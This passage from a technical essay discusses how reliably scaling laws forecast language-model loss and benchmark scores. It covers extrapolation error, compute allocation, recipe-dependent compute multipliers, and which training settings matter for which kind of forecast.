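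The forecasts also depend heavily on the largest runs in the fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers remove these runs, and shows that predictions for 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs get worse without the largest of the small runs. The fit collapses as the range shrinks further.

Reported uncertainty seldom reflects this. Using simulated scaling data, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) found that standard least-squares confidence intervals contain the true loss too rarely beyond the fitted compute range. These intervals assume that the formula is correct and the errors are well behaved, and extrapolation tends to violate both assumptions.

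If the batch size will change between the small runs and the large one, a forecaster can include it as a variable in the scaling formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* predicts loss from model size, batch size and the number of weight updates, and its method extrapolated better than the Chinchilla formula over up to a 1,000-fold increase in compute.

Once the large run has started, Bergsma and colleagues suggest comparing its loss curve with the shared curve from smaller models to extrapolate the final loss. This works only if the settings scale consistently enough for the curves to coincide. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader law that covers losses, evaluation scores and parameter norms at any point in training, tested across several optimisers and hyperparameters.

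### How errors grow with extrapolation

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes scaling laws as essentially a way to divide compute between model size and data. That division is robust to errors. If two laws agree on the best model size at 10^21 FLOPs but have allocation exponents of 0.73 and 0.50, their best sizes at 10^24 FLOPs differ by a factor of 1,000^0.23, or 4.9. With exponents of 0.57 and 0.50, they differ by a factor of 1.6.

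The loss suffers much less because each isoFLOP curve is flat near its minimum. Let z be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chosen model size and the best one. Expanding the Chinchilla formula around its minimum gives

extra reducible loss ≈ ½ · αβ · z² (as a fraction of the reducible loss)

Dividing by the loss exponent αβ/(α+β) converts this into compute. If m is the factor by which the run exceeds the compute a well-sized model would need, then

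ln m ≈ ½ · (α + β) · z²

With the refitted constants, (α + β)/2 is about 0.36. The exact formula gives these results at 10^24 FLOPs for models that are too large:

| Exponents compared | Error in model size | Extra loss (nats) | Compute factor m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 and 0.50 | 1.6 times | 0.002 | 1.09 |
| 0.73 and 0.50 | 4.9 times | 0.024 | 2.4 |

Using the 2020 exponent would therefore waste more than half of the compute, while using the one Porian and colleagues found before they tuned the optimiser would waste about 8 per cent. Since z is the error in the exponent times the logarithm of the extrapolation factor, the waste grows slowly at first. An error of 0.05 wastes about 4 per cent over three orders of magnitude and 11 per cent over five. A developer who only needs to choose a model size can ignore any setting that moves the exponent by a few hundredths.

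A loss forecast has no minimum to protect it, so a forecaster has to be much stricter about settings that tilt the loss curve.

### Converting a loss gap into compute

A gap in loss between two settings means little until the forecaster compares it with the gain from more compute. Dividing the gap by the fall in loss per doubling of compute gives its size in doublings. For a law with reducible loss R and loss exponent γ, one doubling lowers the loss by

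R · (1 − 2^(−γ))

This gain shrinks as compute grows, so the conversion has to use the slope at the scale of the forecast. In the tokenizer study by Limisiewicz and colleagues, the BPE models' loss fell by 0.018 bits per byte between 10^21 and 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. At that slope, the gap of 0.016 that the straight-line fit gave for the shortened tokenizer at 10^23 FLOPs equals just under one doubling of compute, or a factor of 1.9. But the fitted slope at 10^23 is only about 0.009 per doubling, so the same gap equals nearly two doublings, or a factor of well over three.

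By the same conversion, Delphi's 0.2 per cent error is equivalent to about 11 per cent of the compute at 10^23 FLOPs and about 30 per cent at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the training compute of Llama 3's largest model.

### Forecasts across recipes and years

Marin's change from dense models to mixtures of experts shows how quickly an accurate law goes out of date. Hall puts the new recipe's speedup over Delphi at 6.7 times in theory and 3.6 times in practice on Google's TPU v4 chips. At 10^23 FLOPs, 6.7 times as much compute lowers the loss by about 0.06 nats, or 3 per cent, which is 15 times Delphi's forecast error. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports an even larger change in benchmark results. Snowball beat the older 32-billion-parameter model on that model's launch benchmarks, using a tenth of the compute.

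If the new recipe saved the same fraction of compute at every scale, the forecaster could replace C with mC in the old law. But many gains grow with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which mixtures of experts reduce compute by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOPs and 4 at 10^25.

That example corresponds to a small change in the exponent. A multiplier that grows from 1.1 to 4 over five orders of magnitude grows as C^0.11. The new recipe's loss then falls as

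(C · C^0.11)^(−γ) = C^(−1.11γ)

With the refitted constants, the loss exponent rises from 0.178 to 0.198. Few scaling studies could detect a difference of 0.02, yet ignoring it would make the forecast wrong by a factor of 3.6 in compute.

Davidson thinks this matters less for estimates of progress inside AI companies, because he guesses that the companies measure progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. The argument doesn't help an outside forecaster who compares a small experiment from one year with a large run from another.

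The compute multiplier between two recipes also depends on the text used to measure it. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) fits loss in bits per byte against 6ND and calculates how much less compute the company's own recipe needs to match each of four open-weight models.

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29 times | 48 times | 31 times | 47 times |
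| Research papers | 24 times | 45 times | 41 times | 35 times |
| Mathematical reasoning | 72 times | 127 times | 58 times | 15 times |

On code, Nemotron 3 Ultra needs 47 times the compute of Magic's recipe. On mathematics it needs 15 times, and DeepSeek V4 Pro needs 127 times. Because the ratio varies by subject, no single constant converts one recipe's scaling law into another's. Differences in training data probably explain much of this variation. The gaps can also change with scale. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 transformers at matched budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs and found that the gaps between test sets did not all follow the same course as compute grew.

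### Today's runs and the tested range

Controlled tests of individual settings use far less compute than today's large models. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with about half of GPT-3's compute, which was about 50 times less than DeepSeek used, so DeepSeek's model used roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOPs. The table compares the tested ranges with Llama 3's largest model, which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs.

| Setting | Largest compute in a controlled test (FLOPs) | Distance to 3.8 × 10^25 |
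|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate decay, with isoFLOP fits | 2.6 × 10^19 | 1.5 million times |
| Context length, at a fixed number of tokens | about 10^20 | 400,000 times |
| Tokenizer | 2 × 10^21 | 19,000 times |
| Muon, SOAP and similar optimisers | about 3 × 10^21 | 14,000 times |
| Learning-rate transfer rules | 6 × 10^21 | 6,000 times |

Even the smallest of these distances is 20 times longer than Delphi's 300-fold extrapolation. Delphi and the later Marin runs reached higher compute, but they used one recipe at a time, so we can't tell from them how a setting's effect changes at that scale.

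Measurements from closed laboratories don't fill the gap either. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) discusses OpenAI's measurements of next-token prediction on held-out code, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model. They are good evidence that pretraining still improves, but the chart plots the results by date, so each step combines more compute with a new recipe and new data.

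A recipe can also stop working when developers run short of new text and train on the same documents repeatedly. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, found that larger models then need much stronger weight decay. Under earlier recipes, the loss on a fixed dataset got worse as compute grew. It kept falling when they scaled weight decay and other hyperparameters by a fitted rule and averaged several models together. The rule stayed close to optimal at 16 times the compute used to fit it. Their formula for the loss has an extra term for overfitting, which grows with model size and the number of passes over the data. The term is zero for a single pass, so a law fitted to single-pass runs would miss it.

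### From loss to benchmark scores

Marin forecasts scores on MMLU (exam questions), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics). It first fits a scaling law to what it calls soft metrics, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer in a multiple-choice test. It then uses a pool of other developers' models to relate each soft metric to the final score. Below about 10^21 FLOPs, the scores stayed near chance while the probabilities improved steadily, so a law fitted directly to small models' scores would have had almost no trend to extrapolate.

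The second step uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

score = g + (h − g) / (1 + e^(−k(s − s₀)))

Here s is the soft metric, g the score from guessing, h the highest score, k the steepness and s₀ the midpoint. The effect of an error in s depends on where the model is on the curve. If g is 25 per cent and h is 100 per cent, an error that moves k·s by 0.2 changes the score by nearly 4 points at the midpoint, but by less than 1 point when the score is 30 per cent. A forecaster can therefore ignore a small loss error for a model near chance or near the ceiling, but has to be more careful in between.

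In 2025, researchers at Apple fitted accuracy directly to the training budget, without first predicting the loss. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy followed a power law in compute. This method avoids errors in converting loss to accuracy, but the law's constants still depend on the whole training recipe, including the data.

*LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relation between models' losses on one text and their losses on another depends largely on the pretraining data, while context length and optimiser settings have a negligible effect. A forecaster with a reliable loss forecast can therefore usually ignore the optimiser, but not the pretraining data. Marin puts corresponding effort into its data. In *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, Held (2026) describes just over 1,000 small training runs that the Marin team used to predict benchmark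 performance from how often the model sees documents from each of 200 groups, defined by topic and quality.

Relations between losses do not fully hold for task scores. In experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues, the best context length was shorter for task scores than for loss. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's comparison of tokenizers, bits per byte only weakly predicted benchmark scores.

### Which settings matter for which forecast

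In the table, "constant" means the forecaster can measure the effect once and apply the same correction at every scale. "Model" means the effect needs a rule or a term that changes with compute. The last column assumes the forecaster already has a good estimate of the loss and the same training data.

| Setting | Larger run, same recipe | Best model size, new recipe | Loss, new recipe | Benchmark score from loss |
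|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Ignore | Constant: keep bytes per parameter the same | Model: the gap between tokenizers drifts with compute | Model: refit the relation for each tokenizer |
| Context length | Ignore if it never changes | Ignore for short windows; model attention compute for long ones | Constant near the tested scale | Ignore, unless prompts approach the window's length |
| Learning-rate schedule | Ignore if warmup and decay keep their share of the run | Ignore decay; model a warmup of fixed length | Model: the gain from decay is equivalent to more compute at larger scales | Ignore small differences in the final rate |
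| Peak learning rate and batch size | Model | Model | Model | Ignore |
| Muon or SOAP in place of AdamW | Ignore | Constant, near the compute-optimal length | Constant, near the compute-optimal length | Ignore |
| ADANA in place of AdamW | Ignore | Model | Model | Ignore |
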